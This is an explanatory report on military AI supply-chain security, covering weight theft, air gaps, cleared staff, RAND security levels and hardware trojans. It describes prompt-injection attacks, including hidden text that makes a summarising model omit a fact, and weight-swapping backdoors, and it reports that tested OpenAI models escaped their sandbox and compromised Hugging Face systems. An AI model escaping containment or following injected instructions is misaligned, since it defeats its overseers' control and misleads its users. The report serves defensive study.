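# Security of military AI supply chains: machine learning models on classified and insecure hardware

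## What a military AI system consists of and where it runs

Armed forces use machine learning models to identify objects in drone and satellite images, guide unmanned vehicles, and search and draft documents. A machine learning model is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces a set of numbers, often billions, called the model weights. These determine what the model does, so anyone who copies them has the model. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs.

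The AI supply chain of a fielded system includes everything and everyone the system depends on: chips, firmware (the low-level software inside a device), other software, data, weights, hosting and maintenance staff. Private companies, some of them abroad, supply most of it, and a defence ministry can inspect only part of what it buys. An enemy who cannot get near a headquarters may still be able to reach a chip factory, a public dataset or a contractor's laptop.

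### One model, from the chip factory to the screen

Suppose an air force wants a model that marks vehicles in video from a surveillance drone. The steps in this example are ordinary.

The first component is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, most commonly a graphics processing unit (GPU). A firm such as NVIDIA designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes it. Other firms package it, mount it on a board and write the firmware. A server maker then assembles the machine, which a cloud company or defence contractor buys. The air force controls none of these steps, though it can choose the seller and test what arrives.

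The air force also needs images to train the model, and its own drone footage is rarely enough. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that most organisations use public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling data costs so much. A contractor's staff label the images by drawing boxes around the trucks. A script then crops and rescales the images, and anyone who tampers with that script can skew what the model learns without editing the original images.

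Developers usually download a model that already recognises everyday objects and train it further on the military images, using a free software framework such as PyTorch. Company engineers and volunteers maintain the framework, which depends on packages written by many other people. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software, using the same name as a package that PyTorch's nightly test versions needed. The standard installer gave the attacker's package priority, and the package then sent user names and files from victims' machines to the attacker.

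The finished weights are too large for a drone's computer, so engineers shrink them. Quantization stores each number at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in training, and pruning removes some of the numbers. An integrator, the contractor that joins the parts into a working system, loads the result onto a small onboard board such as NVIDIA's Jetson. In flight, the model processes the camera's images and outputs boxes with confidence scores. A radio link sends these to an operator, who sees a coloured rectangle around a truck. The screen does not show which dataset, framework or foundry the system depends on. Each time a contractor patches the software or retrains the model on new footage after delivery, most of the people in the supply chain handle the system again.

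Control is divided much less evenly with a large language model such as ChatGPT. The vendor gathers the data, trains the model and keeps the weights, and the military buys access to a service.

### Classification and Impact Levels

The United States sorts classified information into three levels by the harm its disclosure could do to national security: confidential (damage), secret (serious damage) and top secret (exceptionally grave damage). Special access programs further restrict information to people cleared for that specific program. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War, uses NIPRNet for unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for secret and JWICS for top secret. SIPRNet and JWICS are classified networks, meaning government networks approved for classified information and separated from the public internet.

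Cloud services have their own scale of Impact Levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks, defines in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Each level reflects both how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if its confidentiality, integrity or availability were lost. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

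| Impact Level | Information | Where it may sit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified with low sensitivity | Any type of cloud, open to the internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy obliges an agency to protect | A shared cloud with strong virtual separation between customers |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | A cloud for federal or Pentagon customers only |
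| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Dedicated machines in an approved facility, normally on SIPRNet |
| "7" | Above secret | Outside the guide |

In one passage of the guide, DISA allows logical separation (separation by software) at Levels 2, 4 and 5. In another, it requires physical separation at Level 5 from customers outside the federal government, but notes that the passage is under review. The guide has no entry for Level 7 because it leaves everything above secret to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems. DISA once had a section on clouds above Level 6 but deleted it to avoid confusion, according to the change log of an earlier edition, *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

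Approval takes two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorization, which covers one service and not the company that sells it. An official at the military organisation that wants to use the service then accepts the remaining risk. An application that runs on another company's cloud inherits that cloud's compliance or its failings. The level describes how information in a cloud is protected, not whether a model in that cloud gives correct answers.

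### Three settings

The first setting is a vendor's accredited cloud. Google Cloud, for example, holds a Level 5 authorization, according to its *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. A user sends a question over the unclassified network to the vendor's data centre, accelerators there run the inference, and the answer comes back. The vendor owns the machines and its staff maintain them. The Pentagon keeps ownership of its data, and DISA wants the Pentagon to hold the encryption keys for anything stored in the cloud. Holding the keys protects stored files but does much less for data being processed, because an accelerator normally has to decrypt data before computing with it. DISA also expects services at Levels 4 and 5 to keep working if the Pentagon cuts its internet connections during a conflict.

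A model that uses data on a classified network has to run on that network, but military personnel don't have to operate it. Microsoft sells a secret-level cloud, Azure Government Secret, with three regions more than 500 miles apart and a direct connection to SIPRNet. Cleared US citizens operate it, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. DISA requires such a cloud to be a closed, self-contained environment on its own hardware, but also expects it to be "an exact or close copy" of the vendor's commercial product. The secret version therefore shares the commercial version's design and presumably some of its undiscovered bugs. Some networks also have an air gap, meaning no direct connection to less trusted networks, so every update requires a deliberate transfer.

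The third setting is the edge device, a computer in the field that runs a model locally, such as the one inside the surveillance drone. An enemy can jam a radio link, so a drone that must keep working without one has to carry the model's weights on board. The military unit has most of the day-to-day control over the device, and the vendor has little, but the unit loses that control if the drone comes down in enemy-held territory.

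### Sensitive hardware and insecure hardware

Sensitive hardware and insecure hardware are easily confused. Hardware is sensitive if it holds secrets, or would reveal them if an enemy captured it. It is insecure if nobody can show that it does only what its owner intends. Even a chip that works only as intended can be insecure in this sense if the buyer cannot check the design, the factory and the firmware.

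Hardware can be sensitive, insecure, or both. A spare office computer of unknown origin with an empty disk is insecure but hardly sensitive. An encryption device that a government designed and built under its own supervision is extremely sensitive and may be quite secure. The drone's onboard computer is both sensitive and insecure because it holds the weights, and perhaps the mission plan, on a commercial board that the air force cannot fully inspect. So is an accelerator in a secret-level data centre, where classified questions and a vendor's weights pass through its memory. Locking the building reduces the number of people who can exploit the chip, but it remains sensitive and insecure.

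The overlap matters because hardware can leak secrets even when no one has sabotaged it. Smith and Ingram cite the Hermes attack of 2021, in which researchers with physical access to a machine recovered an entire neural network by reading the unencrypted traffic between the rest of the computer and a GPU that was working as designed.

### Theft, alteration and denial

An attacker may want to steal something, alter it, or prevent its owner from using it. These aims correspond to the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability in DISA's definition. A single file of model weights, for example, is exposed to all three.

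Weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may not notice. The thief gains a model that may have cost a great deal to train and can study it at leisure. With the weights, an attacker can calculate precisely which small changes to an image will make the model err, rather than having to infer its behaviour from its answers to queries. Weights can also reveal training data. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model, which suggests that a model trained on classified imagery could expose some of that imagery.

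An altered model still runs but misbehaves. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir showed in 2023 that simple changes to the weights of a face recognition network could make it fail only on chosen people, whom an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to include. A digital signature on the file exposes tampering after signing, but if the attacker altered the model earlier, the sabotaged version will pass the signature check. Smith and Ingram argue that an intruder who already has access to the network will often find it more practical to attack the AI component by such ordinary means than by the mathematical methods that fill the academic literature.

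An attacker can deny use of a model by deleting its weights. An attacker can also leave the weights intact but unusable by slowing the accelerators, cutting the link to the data centre, or causing so many false alarms that operators stop looking at the model's output. A supplier can lawfully produce the same result by ending a contract or retiring a model. The Impact Levels help least with availability. DISA bases Levels 5 and 6 on high confidentiality and high integrity, written as "HHx", where the x stands for availability, which each customer has to settle in its own contract.

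The most worrying attacker's aim depends on the setting. Physical theft is easiest at the edge, where the enemy may capture the device. A vendor's cloud is much better guarded, but the user depends on a network connection and a commercial relationship with the vendor. Tampering with the data or the downloaded model, earlier in the supply chain, can affect every setting at once.

A bill from US Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who has access to their model weights (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it, and report suspected incidents affecting the security, integrity or availability of their technology. The bill was still a proposal in October 2026.

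### What is in use

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the portal in February 2026 (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but it only became available to users on 31 August, together with Starshield AI's Grok. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, so the portal handles sensitive but unclassified material (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). ChatGPT is used there mostly for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents.

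James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that by September 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The number of near-daily users is the better guide to dependence, since the 1.7 million includes anyone who tried the portal once. Mazol said that when the administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people were using generative AI, on models the department had put together itself. At the conference where Mazol spoke, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department lacked the computing capacity for the AI now going into everything. A shortage of accelerators can make AI services unavailable even without an attack.

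It is harder to judge how much staff use the portal in their daily work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from May 2026, says staff have deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on it, meaning models that carry out tasks with some independence. But in September, an official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) complained of being unable to build agents there or connect the system to an inbox. Both accounts may be true if the press release counts simple custom assistants as agents and the official wanted software that acts inside other systems.

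On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy their AI on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". It added Oracle a few hours later. The eight companies supply different parts of the supply chain. OpenAI makes models, NVIDIA is best known for accelerators, Oracle and Amazon Web Services rent out computing, and Google does all three. Reflection is a young company that builds open models, whose weights anyone can download. NVIDIA is one of its backers, so the eight suppliers are not all independent of each other.

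Some of the contracts were still unfinished on the day of the announcement, Breaking Defense reported, and the Pentagon gave neither dates nor payments. In September, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, to secret and top secret networks and special access programs as something still to come. Commercial models were certainly running on classified systems by then. Anthropic's Claude was the first, as part of the intelligence system Maven. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of that classified work to other vendors, its technology chief Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters. There is no public information on how many of the eight companies had a working model at each level.

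America's allies buy from some of the same firms. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired its own version of Maven from the American company Palantir for its operational command. That November, its Communications and Information Agency signed a contract with Google Cloud for an air-gapped cloud with AI services to support the centre in Poland where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of the war. The cloud runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google or the internet, but Google still supplies the software.

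## What isolating a classified network protects and what it leaves exposed

Someone has to carry Google's software, and later its updates, into NATO's air-gapped cloud. How much isolation protects a network depends largely on what crosses the boundary and who carries it.

### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. For example, a person might carry a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Data can therefore still cross an air gap. The definition in TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* rules out wireless links as well. The US government's glossary for national security systems uses the term differently, for the point where someone with authority reliably reviews what leaves a system, according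 to *logical perimeter*, an entry from NIST, the US standards institute. Under that definition, carrying a disk by hand does not create an air gap unless its contents are reviewed.

Some classified networks exchange data with less trusted ones through cross-domain systems, devices that inspect data and pass it on under fixed rules. A model on a classified network may need fresh data from outside, and Finch's *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* recommends cross-domain technology to supply it. Finch works for Everfox, which sells such technology, but the need is plausible because a model that tracks current events is of little use without recent data. A connection that transfers data automatically is not an air gap under Shirey's definition, however carefully the device filters the data.

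Encryption, access control and accreditation serve different purposes from an air gap. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, but an encrypted link can still carry a malicious file. Access control determines which users and programs may access which data, usually through software, so a bug or a stolen password can defeat it. Accreditation is an official's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, and does not itself change the machine.

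### The argument from classification

People who say that a model is safe because its network is classified are relying on several claims at once:

1. The network has no connection to the internet, so outside attackers cannot reach it.
2. Staff check whatever they bring in, so nothing hostile enters.
3. Everyone with access holds a security clearance, so nobody inside will do harm.
4. Without a connection, nobody can get the data or the model weights out.
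5. Officials have accredited the system, so somebody has verified all this.

Each claim is partly true, but the conclusion needs all of them.

### Removable media and imported software

Attackers have repeatedly breached air-gapped networks without a connection to them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a count by the security company ESET. ESET found 17 families of malware that used USB devices to get into such networks over 15 years, and suspected state involvement in all of them. The usual method is to infect an internet-connected computer and wait for someone to carry a USB stick from it to the isolated network. Almost half of the malware exploited a software flaw to start automatically when a user plugged in the stick. Almost half could also receive commands, so the attackers could steer it once it was inside the isolated network.

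Classified networks also get connected to the internet by accident. Many secret and top secret networks run automatic tests for unwanted contact with the internet, and one unnamed expert told RAND that such contact occurred about 300 times a year. It is unclear whether that figure covers one network or many. RAND also describes how an attacker could get staff to break the isolation themselves, by disrupting an important service and waiting for hurried technicians to connect debugging equipment that they would normally keep out.

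Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions notes in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* that agencies also bring third-party and open-source models into air-gapped environments, and he urges them to scan and test each one first. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a reviewer reads source code, so a backdoor planted before the import may well come in with the file.

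The software around a model is easier to inspect than the model itself, but it is often flawed. In December 2023 researchers reported a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, that let an attacker run code remotely. Reports of four critical flaws in MLflow, a platform for managing machine learning projects, followed a month later. An isolated server running the affected software keeps these flaws until someone physically brings in the fix.

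### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part came from the user and which from a document, but this does not reliably stop the model from following instructions in the document. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by putting instructions in text that a model will read.

Suppose an analyst on a secret network asks a model to summarise 200 foreign news articles and captured files. One of them contains an instruction, in tiny white type, not to mention a certain bridge. If the attack works, the analyst gets a fluent summary that omits the bridge. The attacker never connected to the network and did not need to know it existed. A virus scanner would probably pass the file, because it contains only words.

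The damage from prompt injection depends on what the model can do besides write text. RAND describes an attack on MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into program code. The attacker's prompts made the model write code that exposed the application's internal settings, and could also make the application run code that never finished. On an isolated network, prompt injection mainly threatens the system's integrity and availability, unless the attacker also has a way to send stolen data out.

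Screening incoming data offers only partial protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI companies that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It would require them to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automatic detection and human review are complete. But it also describes reliable detection of adversarial content as an unsolved research problem and the best available defences as inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A human reviewer might notice white text hidden in one article, but is less likely to notice it after checking dozens of files.

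A model can reveal classified information to the wrong user even when nobody has tampered with the documents it draws on. Many systems search a store of files and pass the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the store holds files at several levels of classification and the search ignores the user's clearance, the answer may summarise a document the user is not allowed to see. The user never opens the document and may not realise anything has gone wrong. Isolating the network does not prevent this, because the information never leaves it.

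### Cleared staff and the digital escorts

Shirey defines an inside attack as the use of authorised access in a way that whoever granted it did not approve. The background check for a clearance reduces this risk, but it does not measure technical skill or prevent carelessness. Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that daily conversation with chatbots on the unclassified portal GenAI.mil will gradually make staff less discreet. Cody cites research showing that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people, but does not cite any breach of the portal.

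A cleared supervisor may not understand the work being supervised. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. To work around this rule, Microsoft gave each foreign engineer a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance. The engineer took on a repair request, met the escort in a video call and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system.

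The escorts were supposed to prevent espionage and sabotage, but many could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global, a contractor, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a secret clearance, but technical skills were only preferred. The firm's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China, according to one of its members. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script labeled as a server repair did something malicious, but he also said such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

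Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it also relied on internal approval of requests and automated code reviews. ProPublica found no attacks made through the escorts. The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data, and Microsoft says cleared US citizens operate its secret cloud. So the case does not show that foreign engineers worked on classified networks.

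Microsoft's digital escort arrangement counts heavily against the idea that accreditation means somebody has checked. A spokesperson for DISA, the agency that authorises the Pentagon's clouds, at first could find nobody there who had heard of digital escorts. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but ProPublica later obtained the security plan the company had given the Pentagon, and it did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Officials had approved the plan without that information.

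In July, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code, ProPublica reported. The letter was milder than a cure notice, which can lead to termination of a contract. In September, the Pentagon changed its cloud rules. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on the systems, escorts must be technically qualified in the work they supervise, and vendors must log each command and the identity and country of the people involved. Federal guidelines already recommended technically qualified escorts for maintenance at physical sites.

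Congress then added a ban to the annual defence law, which President Trump signed in December 2025. ProPublica describes the ban as covering anyone based in China or another adversarial country, whereas GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as covering citizens of those countries. Only the second description would include a Chinese citizen who works in Seattle. Engineers in India or Europe can still do the work under escort if the Pentagon accepts the risk.

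The new rules restrict who maintains a cloud, but not who wrote its code. Microsoft's Indy Crowley, who promoted the escort model to officials, once asked a federal official whether only US citizens had written the code in products from other suppliers such as IBM, and the official could not say. A secret-level cloud should closely copy the commercial product, so code written by a global workforce reaches the secret network too.

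Software can also act as an insider and break isolation from within. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported in July 2026 that models OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.

### Stealing weights from the machines that host them

To answer questions, a server must load the model's weights from a disk, decrypt them if necessary and copy them into the accelerators' memory. An intruder who gains administrator rights over the server can copy the weights during this process. There may also be copies nearby that are easier to steal, such as a backup, a file left over from training, or one that a researcher meant to delete.

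RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and some don't require access to the file. A side channel, such as variations in a machine's power use, usually leaks data too slowly to reveal the weights, but it can reveal the short key that decrypts them. Someone with ordinary access to a model can also train an imitation on its answers, or try to calculate the weights from those answers. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models this way. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

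The thief then has to get the weights out, which is harder when the model is large. The largest models take up terabytes. A terabyte takes about 93 days to send over a connection limited to one megabit per second, but a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. Some of RAND's experts therefore thought limits on outgoing traffic extremely useful, though others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. An object detector of 50 megabytes, small enough for a drone, would take only seven minutes to send even over the slow connection, and a thief who captures the drone doesn't need a connection at all. Traffic limits also don't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

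Isolating one copy of a model also does nothing to protect other copies. If a vendor runs the same model in its commercial cloud, a thief can try to steal the weights there instead. Isolation protects a model much better when the military has trained it further on secret data, because the modified weights may exist only on the classified network.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts defences against the theft of model weights into five security levels, according to the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

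| Security level | Should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, internal reviews |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying harder, an elite outside team that attacks the system as a test, two independent layers of security |
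| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use where available, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Complete isolation appears only at the top of RAND's scale, Security Level 5, as one measure among dozens. An air gap alone therefore doesn't bring a system to Level 5, and a system whose staff can freely copy weights to a disk would fail at Level 3. RAND's scale is separate from DISA's Impact Levels. Thiergart and colleagues plan to publish a detailed comparison of Impact Level 6 with Security Level 5 in a later edition.

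In 2024 RAND judged Level 5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed about what the upper levels need. Some thought the Level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. The upper levels are therefore better read as informed estimates than as tested standards.

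Work on Level 5 has advanced since then, mostly through proposals and designs. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to let AI companies reach it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in enclaves inside an already air-gapped network. Only signed code runs there, and the outgoing connection is physically too slow to carry the weights out. Larger transfers have to go by encrypted disk. The network can span several sites joined by encrypted lines, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against such an attacker.

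RAND's original levels cover only theft, so a system could reach Level 5 and still run a model that someone had sabotaged before it arrived. The draft standard also covers integrity and availability. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renamed the original levels "weight security levels" and added five "insight security levels" for the techniques used to build models. Employees know these techniques and can reveal one in a short conversation. The experts consulted for the report rated recruitment of insiders and similar human threats as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

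### What secrecy costs

Isolation and secrecy also take away some ordinary protections, such as prompt security fixes. Wilcom writes that commercial clouds get new AI services and their security improvements much earlier than air-gapped ones, which have to wait for authorisation. During the wait, an attacker who gets a USB stick across the gap can exploit a publicly known flaw instead of using up a secret one. Old flaws stay useful to attackers for years. RAND's examples include the SamSam extortion software, which between 2015 and 2018 exploited flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. But hurrying updates in is also risky, because each one is another import that staff have to check.

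Isolating a network also prevents the vendor from seeing queries to its model. RAND's Level 3 includes monitoring queries and blocking malicious ones. In a commercial service, the vendor can do this and use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. On an isolated network, the military has to find its own people to watch for attacks and recognise them.

Isolating a classified network makes it harder to bring in outside testers. RAND includes external reviews and rewards for reporting flaws among its basic security measures, starting at Level 2. A classified programme can hire cleared testers, but it can't open testing to the public. Public testing of a secret system's commercial version partly makes up for this, because a flaw found in one is probably present in the other. But outsiders can't test what the military has added, such as its own training data or the connections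 between the model and classified databases.

Secrecy can also hide bad security arrangements. Neither Microsoft nor DISA would release the documents that were supposed to describe the escort system. In 2024 a former contractor, Tom Schiller, reported the system to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case and referred the information to management. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the work only after journalists revealed the arrangement.

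### Why isolate at all

Isolation is still worthwhile. Most attackers work remotely, scanning the internet for unpatched machines, trying stolen passwords and sending deceptive emails, and an air gap stops nearly all of them from connecting. Even a state needs more effort and luck to reach an isolated network than a connected one. A military that put its secret models online would be relying on off-the-shelf products and standard practice, which RAND judged cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

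ESET's count of 17 malware families fits this view, since 17 in 15 years is few and all were suspected to be the work of states. The true number is probably higher, because many of the 17 ran for years before anyone noticed. The remaining attackers are foreign intelligence services, which worry a defence ministry most and have the patience to recruit an employee or wait for someone to plug in a USB stick.

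Isolation protects a classified network most when little data has to cross its boundary. A model used to search a fixed archive of technical manuals needs few imports, and staff can check each one carefully. But if a model processes thousands of foreign documents a day, it takes in text that an enemy may have written, and an air gap does not make that text trustworthy.

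## Whether the hardware can be trusted

Isolating a network does not make the chips inside it trustworthy. The accelerators on a classified network come from the same commercial factories as everyone else's, and the military has to decide how far to trust them based on evidence collected mostly by others.

### Four things that can be wrong with a chip

A counterfeit part is one sold as something it is not, such as an old chip pulled from scrap and relabelled as new. The seller usually wants money, not the customer's secrets, but the part may fail early. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts.

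A design flaw is an unintentional mistake present in every copy of the chip. A manufacturer backdoor is a hidden means of access that the company builds in on purpose, perhaps under pressure from its government. Chinese officials have voiced suspicion that NVIDIA's chips contain backdoors, which NVIDIA denies. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry that stays dormant until something triggers it. A supplier or rogue employee may insert one without the company's knowledge.

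The remedy depends on the type of hardware problem. Buying from an authorised distributor keeps out most counterfeits but does nothing about a flaw, a backdoor or a trojan in the genuine product. Changing manufacturers gets rid of one company's backdoor. The manufacturer can sometimes patch a design flaw through firmware, but no patch can remove extra circuitry from a finished chip.

A chip's label and settings are weak evidence of what it is. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes turning an NVIDIA card sold for cryptocurrency mining into what is effectively an A100, a data-centre accelerator. The converted card has 80 gigabytes of usable memory instead of 8 and runs about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. Kate did this by altering settings that NVIDIA fixes permanently at the factory. The change made this card better than its label indicated,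 but anyone who has held a chip may have altered the settings that a buyer uses to identify it.

### Where the faults enter

Many companies handle a chip before the military does, and the opportunities change along the way.

| Stage | Who handles the chip | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company, vendors of ready-made circuit blocks, makers of design software | Design flaws, manufacturer backdoors, trojans in a bought-in block |
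| Fabrication | The foundry, and anyone who intercepts the design files on their way there | Trojans added to a sound design |
| Packaging and assembly | Packaging firms, board makers, server makers | Counterfeit parts, altered firmware, extra components on the board |
| Delivery and repair | Resellers, shippers, technicians | Relabelled parts, spying devices fitted in transit |

Circuit blocks deserve particular attention because they give outsiders a part in designing the chip. Most companies license finished blocks from specialists, sometimes in encrypted form, rather than design every part themselves. According to *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023), a single dishonest participant is often enough for a trojan to succeed.

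A buyer who wants to check a finished chip has to deal with billions of transistors, each a few dozen nanometres across or smaller. Testers ordinarily feed in inputs and compare the outputs with the specification, but a trojan's designer picks a trigger that they are unlikely to try. Engineers can instead inspect the circuit by stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, and using software to reconstruct the wiring. They then have to work out whether anything in an unfamiliar design is malicious.

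Finding a trojan is much easier with a clean reference chip for comparison, but no clean version exists if the designer or a supplier inserted the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues think a state could carry out such an investigation but not repeat it for every chip it buys. Stripping a chip also destroys it, so the buyer can inspect only a sample and has to assume that the installed chips are the same.

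Firmware is easier to change than circuitry and easier to check, although many organisations don't check it. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security. The demonstration showed that an attacker who compromises the infrastructure under a model can affect the model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but NVIDIA's participation makes it somewhat more credible.

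### A trojan that swaps a model's weights

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) say they were the first to aim a hardware trojan at a neural network. They considered a chip with a trained model built permanently into its circuits, and an attacker at the foundry or at a supplier of circuit blocks who could read the model from the design. In their experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, altering on average 0.03% of the neurons in one layer made a network misread an image the attacker had chosen, without changing its answers on the test images.

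Clements and Lao's attacker has to know the model when the chip is made. That is rarely possible with a general-purpose accelerator, because the model usually doesn't exist yet. Warnecke and colleagues avoided this requirement with a trojan that an attacker can program after the chip is in use. They put it into the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design that runs on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture), and used it to attack a model that recognises traffic signs.

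The trojan replaced 30 of the model's weights with the attacker's values. When a stop sign carried a particular pattern covering 6.25% of the image, the model classified it as a right-of-way sign about 78% of the time. On ordinary test images the model was about 94% accurate, the same as the untampered version on the same hardware. The trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and did not slow it down. Warnecke and colleagues put the 30 weights at 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage fits only the final layer, which has about 43,700 parameters. The 30 weights would be a far smaller share of the whole network.

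Checks on the model file miss this attack because the file never changes. Suppose the surveillance drone verifies a digital signature on its weights every time it starts. The signature is valid because the weights in storage are the ones the contractor signed. The accelerator swaps the 30 values only after it receives the weights, where the checking software cannot inspect them. Tools that search a model for hidden backdoors also fail, because the model they examine is clean.

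Warnecke and colleagues suggest that a buyer could run many inputs through the accelerator, run the same model in software on another machine, and compare the results. They warn that this would reveal a discrepancy without identifying the backdoor or its trigger. The accelerator also computes correctly until the attacker programs the trojan, so an acceptance test on the day of delivery would find nothing, and the comparison has to continue while the accelerator is in use.

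The attack is also hard to carry out. The attacker needs access first to the design or the factory and later to a deployed device or its updates, and needs a copy of the model in between. A well-isolated device may therefore carry a trojan that nobody ever manages to program. A model update could also interfere with the trojan, which as built works only with the original model. The replacement weights themselves, however, mostly kept working when Warnecke and colleagues trained the model further. They argue that states and very large companies can meet these requirements, and that an attacker could put the dormant trojan in every unit of a product and arm it only in selected ones. A military that buys commercial parts could receive the trojan even if nobody in the factory knew who the customer was.

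No hardware trojan is publicly known in any fielded military AI system. The trojans described by Clements and Lao and by Warnecke and colleagues were laboratory demonstrations. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a good trojan would be hard to find and a government that found one would probably keep it secret. But it is consistent with Smith and Ingram's view that an attacker usually has easier options. For most attackers, stealing a password is much easier than corrupting a chip design and waiting years for the right customer to buy the chip.

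### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant for a different situation, where the customer trusts the chip but not the people who run the server. The processor is supposed to stop even the server's administrator from reading the data and model weights in memory. RAND's upper security levels include encrypting weights while they are in use, and confidential computing is the main way to do this.

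It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. On current servers this is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip.
2. As software loads into the protected area, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
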